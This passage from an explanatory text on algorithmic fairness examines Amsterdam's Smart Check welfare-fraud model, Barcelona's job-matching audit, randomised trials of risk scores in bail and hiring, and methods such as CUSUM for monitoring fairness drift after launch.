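A caseworker in Amsterdam reads each welfare application and can pass a suspicious one to an investigator. The investigator may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced, and payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong.

Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them justified, and less bias. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much welfare has to pay it back.

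The model used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. It was an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff could see what had raised a score. It sent applications scoring above 0.56 for investigation.

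The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. Investigators had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The training data therefore covered people who were already under suspicion, but the model would be used to assess everyone who applied. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

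### The shadow run

The city ran the model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were right.

The city's main fairness measure was the false positive share, the proportion of a whole group that was wrongly flagged. On this measure, the model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people of non-Western nationality as people of Western nationality, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

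The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before replacing people with a model. The caseworkers' bias was the opposite of the model's, as they wrongly flagged more women and more Dutch nationals.

Lighthouse Reports published these rates for the first model. The last two rows follow from the others.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
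| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Base rate (implied) | 47% | 60% |
| False negative rate (implied) | 56% | 41% |

It's unclear which data the table describes. Its false positive shares differ by 29 per cent, which fits the 30 per cent reported for the shadow run. But its base rates of 47 and 60 per cent look much more like the training data than like ordinary applications. And a shadow run in which investigators checked only flagged cases couldn't have produced a proper false positive rate, because of the selective labels problem. The table is probably best read as a description of how the first model performed on cases that had already aroused suspicion, and it gives little indication of how many ordinary applicants the model would flag.

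The table also shows that which group appeared worse off depended on the choice of measure. By the false discovery rate, it was Dutch applicants, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. A city that had chosen this measure would have tried to correct the model in the other direction. Amsterdam rejected it as too narrowly focused on the efficiency of the predictions. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

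### Reweighting the training data

To reduce the gap, the city reweighted the training data, changing how much each past case counted when the model learned. It gave more weight to Western applicants who had been worth investigating and less to those who had not, and did the reverse for non-Western applicants.

An invented set of 1,000 cases shows how a common version of the technique works.

| Past cases | Number | Weight | Number × weight |
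|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 270 | 1.13 | 306 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 330 | 0.89 | 294 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 240 | 0.85 | 204 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 160 | 1.23 | 196 |

Before reweighting, 45 per cent of the Western cases and 60 per cent of the non-Western ones were worth investigating. Afterwards the figure was 51 per cent for both. If a feature such as having had several addresses is more common among non-Western applicants, the model is now less likely to treat it as a warning sign.

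Reweighting can correct the data or distort it, depending on why the labels differed. If past investigators were too quick to find fault with non-Western applicants, it removes some of their prejudice from the data. If the difference was real, it trains the model on a false pattern to spread the burden more evenly. The training records can't show which explanation is right, for the reasons given earlier about outcome labels.

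The repair worked by the city's own measure. The false positive share was now almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, and for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

After reweighting, men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had widened substantially. Lighthouse Reports calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed, which is a little too strong, since the impossibility results leave some room to improve several measures at once. Full-time parents had a higher false positive rate than people without children even before reweighting, which widened the gap. The city hadn't noticed because it hadn't checked the results for parents.

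This side effect isn't very surprising. Nationality wasn't one of the model's 15 features, so reweighting could only change how the model used those features, and that affected everyone who shared them.

Reweighting can also harm the group it is supposed to help. In experiments with six types of model, *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found that the technique raised false negative rates by 3.9 to 6.2 percentage points in groups where the predicted event was more common. In Amsterdam, a false negative can harm the applicant, even though it may seem to benefit them. If the model misses more of the mistakes that non-Western applicants make, more of those applicants will be overpaid and end up in debt, which the city was trying to prevent.

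Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that reweighting might reduce bias against migrants overall but still leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

In the *Researchworthiness* entry of the government's public Algorithm Register, the city stated that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and picks out applications better than a member of staff. Both claims were based on tests that had not affected anyone.

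### The live pilot

The city put nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model in 2023. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August, but according to the city's own accounts it started in April.

The model was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right.

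The city's project summary on openresearch.amsterdam is more favorable to the model. It reports that in the final evaluation the model performed better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was "inconclusive". The two accounts of performance are hard to reconcile. If caseworkers sent 100 people for investigation and 55 of them had done nothing wrong, a model that flagged 150 people with the same success rate would have wrongly flagged about 82. False positives can fall only if the model flags fewer people or is right more often, and Lighthouse Reports, which had the counts, found neither to any real extent. Perhaps the city was comparing the pilot with a different period or using a different measure.

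Accounts also differ on what the caseworkers did. Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Algorithm Register may explain the contradiction. According to its description, one employee checked whether each flagged application was worth investigating, a second investigated, and a third made the decision. By this account, humans reviewed applications only after the model had sorted them, so their reviews could not serve as an independent comparison.

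In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

### Could chance explain the reversal?

A gap of 22 per cent sounds large, but its meaning depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged. The published articles give the total number of applications and the ratio between women and men, without the counts for each sex. The table therefore assumes 800 men and 800 women and tries three different numbers of wrong flags. (Lighthouse Reports has put its data on GitHub, so anyone can redo the calculation with the real counts.)

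| Men wrongly flagged | Women wrongly flagged | 95% interval for women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (5%) | 49 (6%) | 0.82 to 1.84 |
| 80 (10%) | 98 (12%) | 0.93 to 1.62 |
| 160 (20%) | 195 (24%) | 1.01 to 1.47 |

Only the last interval excludes equal treatment, and only narrowly. That row assumes the model wrongly flagged a fifth of men. Since about half its flags were wrong, it would have had to flag around 40 per cent of men, compared with the 7 per cent that caseworkers usually flagged. The first two rows seem more realistic, so chance could well have produced the gap between women and men.

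The change from the shadow run is slightly better evidence than the pilot alone, because men had been worse off in the shadow run, but it is still only suggestive. If the shadow run was the same size as the pilot and had a similar rate of wrong flags, chance would produce a swing from 14 per cent more wrong flags for men to 22 per cent more for women about one time in ten.

The reversal by nationality may be more solid, since Lighthouse Reports describes the Dutch false positive share as substantially higher. The reversal of several groups at once also looks like more than chance, but the comparisons overlap heavily. Most people with Dutch citizenship also count as having Western citizenship, so a chance excess of wrong flags on Dutch applicants would show up in both.

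For women and men, then, the city's word "inconclusive" is probably fairer than "biased". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said that the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating, and wanted another twelve months. That would have been about long enough for a single comparison, such as women with men. If the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of each sex, an equivalence test would need about 3,100 women and 3,100 men, as in the earlier hiring example. At 1,600 applications every three months, the city would have had enough people in a year. If the pilot really took five months, the city would have needed closer to two years. Testing for bias against a small group, such as non-Western parents, would have taken much longer.

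The alderman stopped the pilot because the city couldn't be certain of preventing unwanted discrimination. No pilot, however long, could have provided that certainty. The city would have done better to decide beforehand how large a gap between groups it would tolerate and how many applications it needed to measure a gap of that size.

### Other possible causes

If at least some of the reversal was real, the obvious possible cause is **a change in the applicants**. Statisticians use the term distribution shift for a difference between the cases a model is used on and those it was built or tested on. The mix of people can change, the share with the predicted property can change, or the same facts can come to mean something different. For example, low savings might be a weaker warning sign in a year when prices have risen sharply.

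Smart Check certainly faced one such shift, because it was trained on data about people under suspicion and used on everyone. That shift alone can't explain the reversal, because the shadow run also used ordinary applications. The cause must be something that changed between the shadow run and the pilot. At least a year separated the last application in the shadow run from the start of the pilot. The city could have checked fairly easily whether the applicants had changed by comparing the 15 features in the two periods, which doesn't require knowing who was wrongly flagged.

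In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) also argue that whether a remedy works depends strongly on the structure of the shift. They studied two medical applications in which a model that was fair in one setting might not be fair in another, and they propose using conditional independence tests to identify the kind of shift before choosing a remedy. In Amsterdam, researchers might check whether the incomes of women whose applications were worth investigating looked the same in both periods. If they did, and the same held for the other features and groups, the change would lie in how many people in each group made mistakes. If they didn't, the mistakes themselves would look different, and the model would probably need new training data. The shifts in the medical examples were more complicated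 than researchers often assume, so a single adjustment, such as new weights, may well fail to carry over.

**The threshold** was almost certainly wrong. In training data where half the cases are worth investigating, a score of 0.56 means roughly a 56 per cent chance that the case is one of them. Suppose the true figure among ordinary applicants is 7 per cent, and that applications worth investigating look much the same in both sets of data:

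1. A 56 per cent chance is odds of 0.56 ÷ 0.44, or 1.27 to 1.
2. Moving from a base rate of 50 per cent to one of 7 per cent multiplies the odds by 0.07 ÷ 0.93, or 0.075.
3. The new odds are 0.096 to 1, which is a chance of about 9 per cent.

So the model could have been sending people for investigation who had a 91 per cent chance of having done nothing wrong. For a real chance of 56 per cent, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports likewise concludes that the threshold was too low and that raising it would easily have cut the number of investigations. The bias is harder to explain by the threshold, which can't be what changed if it was the same in the shadow run and the pilot. A higher threshold might have made the gaps smaller or larger, as the facial recognition results showed, and the city could have calculated which from the scores it already had.

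The labels may have changed even if the model and the applicants did not. A flag counted as wrong if an employee disagreed with it. In the shadow run, investigators were re-examining applications when their findings had no consequences, and they may have relied on the file alone. In the pilot, they could demand bank statements and visit people's homes. If they found more problems in some groups' bank statements than in others', the false positive shares would change. The pilot's errors also disadvantaged women and Dutch nationals, as caseworkers' errors had in the old process. That could be a coincidence, or the pattern could have come from how Amsterdam's investigators judged cases rather than from the software. A blind review of files from both periods, by the same people, would help to distinguish these explanations.

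**Staff behaviour** is the cause that only a live pilot can reveal. Employees who know that a computer has flagged an application may look harder for a problem, or may resent the computer and dismiss its flags. The city wrote instructions and trained staff not to trust the model too much. Employees could also refer applications that the model had passed. Sending a random half of applications through the old process could have revealed such effects. It would also have shown whether the caseworkers' errors had changed at the same time, which would point to the applicants or the labels as the cause.

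The last possibility is that the reweighted model **was never as fair as it looked**. The city adopted reweighting because of the shadow run's results. If it then judged the new model on the same applications, some of the improvement may have been specific to those applicants, as in the mortgage experiments on d-hacking. The reweighted model would also have flagged some applications that the first model had passed, and unless investigators went back and checked those, nobody knew whether the new flags were right.

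A second shadow run of the reweighted model on applications from early 2023 would have dealt with both problems without affecting any applicant. It would also have shown that the model flagged too many people.

### Auditing data the auditors could not see

Lighthouse Reports asked for the model's code, documents and data in January 2023. The city handed over several versions of the model but could not legally share individual applicants' records. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the two sides then agreed on an arrangement in which the journalists wrote the tests, and city officials ran them on the real data and sent back only totals. The journalists believe this arrangement was the first of its kind.

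These totals were confusion matrices for eight characteristics: gender, being under 30, 40 or 50, Dutch citizenship, Western citizenship, and full-time and part-time parenthood. They covered the training and test data, the shadow run and the pilot, for the model before and after reweighting. The audit found the bias against parents from these totals, which shows that outsiders can make new findings without seeing individual files.

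The arrangement depends on trust, because the city could have returned invented numbers. The journalists saw no sign of that, and their results largely matched the city's internal reports. Their bigger worry was that the city couldn't fully reproduce its own work. It couldn't recreate the original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall pattern was the same. An organisation that wants others to be able to check its results should therefore save the exact data and code used to produce each one.

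The journalists also couldn't answer de Zwart's objection about migrant women with totals for one characteristic at a time. They would have needed separate matrices for combinations of characteristics, and some of those groups might have been too small for the city to release their figures without identifying people. To address the problem of trust, future auditors could have an independent observer watch the tests, or slip in invented records whose correct results only the auditors know.

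### Should the city have run the pilot?

On one view, the pilot succeeded, because the city tested the model on a limited number of people, found that it didn't work and dropped it before it could affect tens of thousands. De Koning said that the team had set out to see whether the model would work, rather than assuming it would. The poor performance alone was a good reason to stop, because a system designed to spare people from investigation was leading to more investigations.

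Others think the city should have stopped sooner. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, told the city in March 2022 to abandon the project. It argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, too few to justify processing everyone's personal data. The city dropped variables such as age in response, but went ahead. In November 2023, De Zwart advised the city to stop, arguing that the model would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify that risk.

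This position has since gained support. In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on risk profiling by governments and for public bodies to stop using it immediately, as van Trigt (2026) reports in *Amnesty International*. *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues that risk profiling is inherently discriminatory and that measures of algorithmic fairness give only an "illusion of clarity".

The pilot couldn't settle this disagreement. If it is wrong to treat people as suspects because they resemble others who made mistakes, it is still wrong when the error rates are equal, so even a perfect result would not have answered the Participation Council's objection. The bad result doesn't prove the Council right either, because a better threshold and newer data might have produced a model that outperformed the caseworkers.

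The critics' case is weakest on the alternative, because when the city dropped Smart Check, it went back to a process that its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold software to a higher standard than human staff. One answer is that a model applies its mistakes to every application, whereas caseworkers differ, though this does little for an applicant whose caseworker is prejudiced. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, accepted that the old process discriminated too, but would rather the city had dealt with the rising cost of living and its own distrust of people on welfare.

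Even someone who thinks the model was worth trying can object to how the city tried it. People in a medical trial normally agree to take part and can leave, but someone who needs money for rent can hardly refuse to have their welfare application screened. Those wrongly flagged also risked questions about their bank account or a home visit, and each percentage point of false positive share in the pilot meant about 16 such people.

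A test like that is easier to defend if it can reveal something that a harmless one can't. The pilot's main findings were that the model flagged too many people, was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to flag, and made more mistakes with some groups than with others. A shadow run with re-investigation could have shown all of this. Only measuring the effect on staff required live decisions, and the published accounts contain very little about that effect.

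A city that still wanted a live pilot could limit the harm by continuing to pay applicants while it investigates them, and by asking for missing documents before anyone visits a home. It could tell applicants that a model is involved and offer a quick review by someone who hasn't seen the score. It could also decide in advance how many wrong flags would make it stop the pilot, and check the results every week. Amsterdam at least had people check each flag before an investigation began, which probably spared some applicants the worst of the model's errors.

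Stopping a pilot also does not end the need for testing. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* that an internal analysis at the UWV, the Dutch national benefits agency, found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. The agency's board had reportedly had the analysis since December. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its own welfare process but had postponed it several times by the time the journalists published their story in 2025.

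## Auditing the whole decision process over time

Smart Check was one step in a process that also involved caseworkers, investigators and the people who decided to apply for welfare. Most automated decision systems are also a middle step in a longer process. Earlier steps determine who gets a score and later steps determine what happens as a result, so testing the software alone can't show how the whole process treats people.

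### How small gaps compound

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a company. A keyword filter removes some applications, then software scores the rest and sends the highest-scoring ones to managers, who interview those applicants and make offers.

| Stage | Men | Women | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the keyword filter | 500 of 1,000 | 450 of 1,000 | 0.90 |
| Score above the threshold | 200 of 500 | 153 of 450 | 0.85 |
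| Get an offer | 50 of 200 | 33 of 153 | 0.86 |
| Whole process | 50 of 1,000 | 33 of 1,000 | 0.66 |

Every stage clears the American four-fifths benchmark of 0.8, but a woman's chance of an offer is only two-thirds of a man's. Because the ratios multiply, three equal stages would each need a ratio of about 0.93 to keep the whole process at 0.8, and seven would each need about 0.97. A vendor's figure of 0.85 for the scoring software is accurate for that stage (second row) but doesn't measure the whole process (fourth row).

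The ratio for a later stage can also be misleading because earlier stages affect who remains. If the keyword filter has stricter requirements for women than for men, the women who pass it will tend to be better candidates than the men. Software that then selected men and women at equal rates would have a ratio of 1 but would still apply a higher standard to women.

For an applicant, the process may span many employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4 million applications, from 3 million people, that one vendor's algorithms had screened. About 26 per cent of Black applicants' applications, and 15 per cent of Asian applicants', went to positions with an adverse impact on their group by US standards. Of the people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4 per cent from all ten, more than chance would produce.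 (If ten unconnected screeners each rejected half of all applicants at random, about one person in a thousand would fail all ten.) No employer could find this problem by auditing itself, because each knows only about its own rejection.

### Barcelona's employment agency

Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, matches registered jobseekers with vacancies. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited the whole process, which has seven stages:

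1. An employer sends in a vacancy.
2. The agency gives it to one of its analysts.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform.
5. TalentClue returns a list of profiles.
6. The analyst reviews the profiles and picks a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews people and chooses.

The data covered September 2017 to September 2022 and contained about 497,000 entries, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy. Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Women were therefore hired at about 93 per cent of the rate for men.

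Larger gaps appeared when Galdón-Clavell looked at who reached the shortlist for different kinds of job.

| Type of job | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 a year | 9.44% | 9.53% | 1.010 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 9.45% | 7.43% | 0.786 |
| Over €24,000 | 8.12% | 6.74% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 11.74% | 12.12% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 11.87% | 9.00% | 0.758 |

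Women also matched with lower-paid vacancies than men in 15 of 20 sectors. Nobody aged 55 or over appeared at any stage, although this group makes up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force. They may never have registered, someone may have dropped them from the data, or analysts may have screened them out using TalentClue, which offered filters for age and sex. The agency kept no record of who used these filters.

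The gap in shortlisting rates between men and women fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no documented retraining or deliberate reform. The overall shortlisting rate halved over the same period, from about 18 to 9 per cent, perhaps because more people were competing for each vacancy. That alone would have cut the gap to a little over 3 points, but women's rate also rose relative to men's, from a ratio of roughly 0.69 to 0.87. An auditor who examined only 2017 would have reported a much more serious problem than one who examined only 2022.

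Galdón-Clavell presents the audit as evidence that equal totals can mask inequality. This is true of the hiring totals, but in 2017 a count of shortlisted men and women would have revealed the gap without any breakdown by salary or hours. Examining the shortlisting stage mattered at least as much as breaking down the data. The hiring totals are also among the audit's weaker figures, because the agency does not systematically collect employers' decisions.

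The audit also had no data on qualifications, skills or experience, so it can't show whether the women and men in the table were equally suitable. The paper reports that gender was missing from 24 per cent of records, but it also counts more than 240,000 entries each for men and women. Those two groups would make up nearly all the entries, so it's unclear which records the 24 per cent refers to.

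The significance tests appear to treat every entry as a separate person, although one candidate can have many entries, which makes the results look more certain than they are. This matters most for non-binary candidates, who were shortlisted at a rate of 3.5 per cent, compared with 11.9 per cent for men. The 3.5 per cent represents 10 shortlisted entries out of 285, and those 285 entries may belong to only a few dozen people.

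Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas.ai, an auditing firm, and recommends continuous evaluation with support from outside providers, a service such firms could sell. The recommendation may still be right, because the changing gap is a good argument for it.

### What the agency could not see

Barcelona Activa used TalentClue to choose people for jobs, but the vendor did not tell the agency or the auditors how the platform matches and ranks people, how much weight it gives each factor, or whether anyone had tested it for fairness. The auditors therefore couldn't determine how much of any gap came from the platform, the analysts or the mix of candidates.

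But the agency caused much of this blindness itself. Analysts did not record their keywords, filters or reasons for rejecting anyone, and nobody kept a list of the profiles that a search left out. With those records, an auditor could have compared the people a search should have found with the people it did find, and then with the people the analyst picked. The auditor could then have separated the platform's contribution from the analysts' without access to the vendor's code.

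A customer can also learn a lot by rerunning a closed system. The algorithms that Bommasani and colleagues studied always give the same output for the same input, so the researchers could work out how each applicant would have fared at positions they never applied for. If its contract allows, an employer could rerun a system on last year's applicants or submit matched pairs of invented ones. Galdón-Clavell wants public agencies to make access to documentation, test results and operational data a condition of purchase. This is sensible because a vendor has much less reason to agree once the customer has signed.

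### A trial with and without the score

A randomised trial can show what would have happened without the software, which records of the process cannot. For each case, the researcher randomly selects whether the decision-maker sees the system's output. The two sets of cases are alike on average, so any difference in the decisions must come from the output or from chance. To test fairness, the researcher compares the gap between groups when the output is shown with the gap when it is hidden. Amsterdam's pilot had no such comparison, which is one reason its results were hard to interpret.

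Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe what they believe was the first real-world trial of this kind with judges and risk scores. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release someone on a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment scores the person's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime, and comes with a recommendation. It uses criminal history and age, but not race or sex. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and court staff gave the judge the assessment only for even-numbered cases.

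The analysis covers the first cases of 1,891 people. These percentages follow from the published counts.

| Required to pay cash bail | Without the assessment | With the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 25% | 26% |
| Women | 21% | 16% |
| Men | 26% | 28% |
| White men | 24% | 27% |
| Non-white men | 29% | 30% |

The assessment hardly changed the total, but the gap between men and women grew from 5 points to 12. On these raw counts, the 95 per cent interval for the change runs from about 2 points narrower to 15 points wider, so chance could explain it. Imai and colleagues then used a statistical model to compare men and women at the same estimated level of risk. In the analysis of violent crime, the assessment significantly widened the gap in every group except the safest. The main version of the model assumes that the judge knew nothing relevant beyond the recorded data, although lawyers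 sometimes told the judge about a person's job or family. The researchers tested how much this assumption mattered and describe the results as preliminary.

The trial found no significant effect on racial differences among men. That is weak reassurance, because the raw counts are compatible with the racial gap shrinking by 10 points or growing by 8. The estimate is imprecise because the analysis has to split nearly 1,900 people by group and then again by whether the judge saw the score.

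The trial also offers a way round the selective labels problem. Nobody knows how many people required to pay cash bail would have stayed out of trouble without it, so neither half of the trial has a known error rate. But the difference between the halves can be calculated:

1. Without the assessment, 52.4 per cent of people got a signature bond and committed no new crime. With it, 53.1 per cent did.
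2. Because chance divided the cases, both halves should contain about the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond.
3. If 0.7 points more of them got one, then 0.7 points fewer needlessly faced cash bail.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, developed this reasoning and found that the assessment did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy overall or for any racial group or sex. They also estimated limits on how the assessment would have done if it had decided alone. It would have required unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did, especially for non-white people.

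The results may not apply to later arrests. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024) warns against generalising from first cases alone, and reports that 968 of 4,445 people in a larger dataset from the county had at least two cases. A judge who sees scores in half the cases may also start to use the scoring system's logic in the other half, which would hide some of the scores' effect. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate how choices in a trial's design can change the effect it measures.

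### Trials in hiring

Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, advertised a real job for a web developer and recruited 507 people from the technology industry to rate the applicants out of 100. Each evaluator rated two men and two women. Some saw first names, some saw first names plus a score from commercial software, and some saw neither.

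When names were shown without the software's score, men scored 2.9 points higher than women on average. The gap was 1.1 points when the score was shown too, and it almost disappeared when names were hidden. The researchers conclude that the software's score "closes the gender gap". The evidence is mixed, because a gap that is significant in one half of an experiment and not in the other may not have changed. After adjustment for the applicants' characteristics, the change in the average gap was about 2 points and could easily have been chance (p = 0.22). Near the top of the rankings, where employers choose whom to hire, the change was 6.6 points and harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.02).

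The software in this experiment scored men and women about equally, so the trial shows what happens when evaluators see even-handed scores. Biased scores might have created a gap between men and women.

In a later experiment, two stages of hiring had opposite effects on women's chances. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, randomly assigned 3,296 applicants for technology jobs to a recorded interview, a live online interview or no interview. Only 40 per cent of those asked for a recording completed it, while 85 per cent of the group with no interview confirmed that they were still interested. Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to finish the recording. Software and professional recruiters then scored the same 1,019 interviews. The software rated women a quarter of a standard deviation above men, while the recruiters rated them slightly below,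 and the share of women was over 10 percentage points higher in shortlists based on the software's scores. A test of the scoring alone would not have detected women's lower completion rate.

The effects a trial can detect therefore depend on what it randomises. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on interviews conducted by a language model. One randomised whether a recruiter saw the interview reports of 1,108 people who had already completed the interview. The other randomly assigned 34,493 applicants to a hiring process with or without the interview, and about three-quarters of those invited to the interview dropped out. Only the second design could measure the effect of that loss. Both experiments focused on the quality of the people selected, not on gaps between groups, and two of the researchers work for the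 company that makes the interview software. An employer could use the second design to test for discrimination by comparing how many people from each group get through the whole process.

### Why human review can help or hurt

A person who reviews software's output can narrow or widen a gap between groups, depending on whose results they change. In Dane County, the judge disagreed with the assessment's recommendation in about 30 per cent of cases when not shown it and 25 per cent when shown it. Since the recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions, especially towards non-white people, the judge's disagreement probably protected some of them. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared shortlists on a real recruitment platform and found that human recruiters produced fairer lists by gender than the software alone. More deliberation by the recruiters led to fairer results.

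The same freedom can do harm, as when the recruiter in the earlier example overruled low scores more readily for men. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023) cites growing evidence that risk assessments mainly benefit white and more affluent defendants and can make things worse for Black and poor ones.

Requiring a human to check every decision therefore does not guarantee fairness. An organisation should record how often staff overrule the software for each group, counting overrides that help the person separately from those that hurt them. Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) similarly measured the software and the human labellers separately across groups at a large technology company.

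### What to monitor after launch

The results of even a good trial apply only to the period it covered, so an organisation that wants to know whether its process is still fair needs to keep measuring outcomes.

| What to record for each group | When it is known | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| People entering and leaving each stage | Immediately | A new filter that shuts a group out |
| Missing group labels and blank fields | Immediately | A broken form, or people declining to answer |
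| Overrides by staff, in each direction | Within days | Staff trusting or resisting the software selectively |
| Share of flags that prove correct | Weeks or months later | Weaker evidence against one group |
| Results of random checks on unflagged cases | Weeks or months later | Errors that would otherwise stay invisible |

These breakdowns can show changes that totals hide. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024) gives an example in which a model's overall performance stays nearly the same while its performance for one group changes substantially.

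The best evidence on how fairness changes over many years comes from surgery. *Emerging algorithmic bias* used data from 1.74 million operations at hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers trained models on data from 2013 to predict deaths, pneumonia and readmissions within 30 days, then checked them by race and sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The gaps between groups changed over time, a problem known as fairness drift. When fairness was drifting, updating the models to keep them accurate for the whole population sometimes restored it and sometimes made the gap worse. The research models were run on past records, so the study can't show how doctors' reactions to the predictions would have changed the results. The findings are still a strong reason to repeat the fairness tests whenever a vendor ships an update, even one that improves accuracy.

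How often to check selection rates depends on the number of cases. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply each month and the tool selects 10 per cent of each, the margin of error on the gap between their selection rates is about 2.6 percentage points for one month, 1.5 for a quarter and 0.8 for a year. A monthly report would catch a filter that suddenly rejected half the women, but detecting a drift of one point takes about a year of data.

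**Repeated testing** creates false alarms, just as making many comparisons at once does. If a fair tool is given a significance test every month, it has a 71 per cent chance of setting off at least one false alarm in two years. Staff who receive many false alarms will learn to ignore them. The Bonferroni correction described earlier would reduce their number, but it would also make a slow decline harder to detect.

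A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is designed for slow declines. A simple version works like this:

1. The organisation chooses a gap it will tolerate, such as 3 points.
2. Each month, it takes the latest gap, subtracts 3 and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, it goes back to zero.
3. If the total passes a limit, such as 4, someone investigates.

Suppose a running total adds each month's gap minus 3 points and never falls below zero. Monthly gaps of 2, 4, 3, 5 and 5 points then give totals of 0, 1, 1, 3 and 5, which trigger an investigation in the fifth month, although none of the gaps looks alarming alone. A lower limit for the total causes more false alarms, while a higher one delays detection. *KAISEN* (2026), which applies the method to medical risk scores, reports both false alarms and delay. An organisation can choose its limit by replaying past data, first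 unchanged to count false alarms and then with an artificial gap added to measure the delay.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tested a CUSUM monitor on 21 combinations of model and dataset under a simulated shift in the data. Nine triggered an alert within two steps of launch because they had never met the fairness limit of 0.1. Five met it at first and triggered an alert seven or eight steps into the shift. Seven never triggered an alert, including one whose gap rose from 0.010 to about 0.13 but did not stay high for long enough. Whether the missing alert in that case is a failure depends on the harm the gap could do. A brief gap may be tolerable in a tool that recommends training courses, but not in one that stops people's benefits.

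**What should trigger action** is less settled. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* lists questions that researchers and policymakers still have to answer, including when to pause a medical tool because its fairness has changed. A reasonable approach is to set two thresholds for such a change before launch. Staff check the data and review a sample of cases when the change reaches the lower threshold, and stop using the output until they understand the problem when it reaches the higher one. The threshold for stopping should be lower when mistakes are hard to reverse, and someone with the authority to switch the system off should be responsible for acting on it.

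**Delayed outcomes** can create a false gap between groups. Suppose a welfare office investigates 100 younger and 100 older claimants in March, and half of each group turn out to have been overpaid. If investigators clear correct claims quickly but need months to prove an overpayment, most of the cases they close by April will be wrong flags. If they also start with the younger claimants, the early figures will make flags on that group look much less reliable. The office should follow everyone flagged in March for a fixed period, such as six months, and compare them with everyone flagged in February, also six months after they were flagged. Until then, it can monitor selection rates and overrides, which don't depend on the outcome.

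### When decisions change the data

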